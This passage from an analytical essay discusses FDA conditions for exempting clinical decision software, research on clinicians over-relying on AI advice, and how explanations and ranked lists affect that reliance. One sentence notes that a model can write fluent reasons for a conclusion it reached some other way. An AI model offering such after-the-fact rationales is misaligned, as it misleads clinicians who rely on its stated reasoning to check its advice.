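The FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. This fits Rosbach and colleagues' finding that time pressure increased the influence of an AI estimate. According to the National Law Review, the agency has removed most of its earlier statements that such software automatically fails a different condition, so time now matters mainly because it affects whether the user can review the advice.

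Fluent reasons alone would not meet these recommendations, because they contain no validation results and a model can write them for a conclusion it reached in some other way. Explanations also had mixed results in the experiments, sometimes helping people accept right advice but not reject wrong advice. Their effect seems to depend on how hard the reasons are to check. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the output was easier than doing the task alone, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more as checking gets harder.

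By that standard, the last item on the FDA's list may be the most useful. A line stating that the record contains no blood cultures would take the resident seconds to confirm and would reveal the weakness in the argument for Still's disease. A page about how the developer validated the software would help a hospital decide whether to buy it, but is unlikely to help anyone spot a mistake on a night shift.

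Another of the exemption's conditions could make clinicians more likely to follow wrong advice. The FDA generally expects exempt software to offer options instead of a single directive, and it accepts a prioritised list. In the radiology experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists repeated GPT-4's wrong diagnosis most often when it came in a ranked list. That was one experiment with an old model, and the exemption doesn't cover software that analyses scans. Still, the result is a reason to test whether a format protects clinicians before treating it as safer.

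The legal condition concerns what the developer intends the software to make possible, so a tool can meet it even if clinicians rarely check its recommendations. According to the guidance, developers may sometimes need usability testing to find out whether their design works. Such a test could include wrong recommendations and count how many clinicians keep a correct diagnosis after seeing them. This would measure independent review more directly than checking whether the software displayed its reasons.
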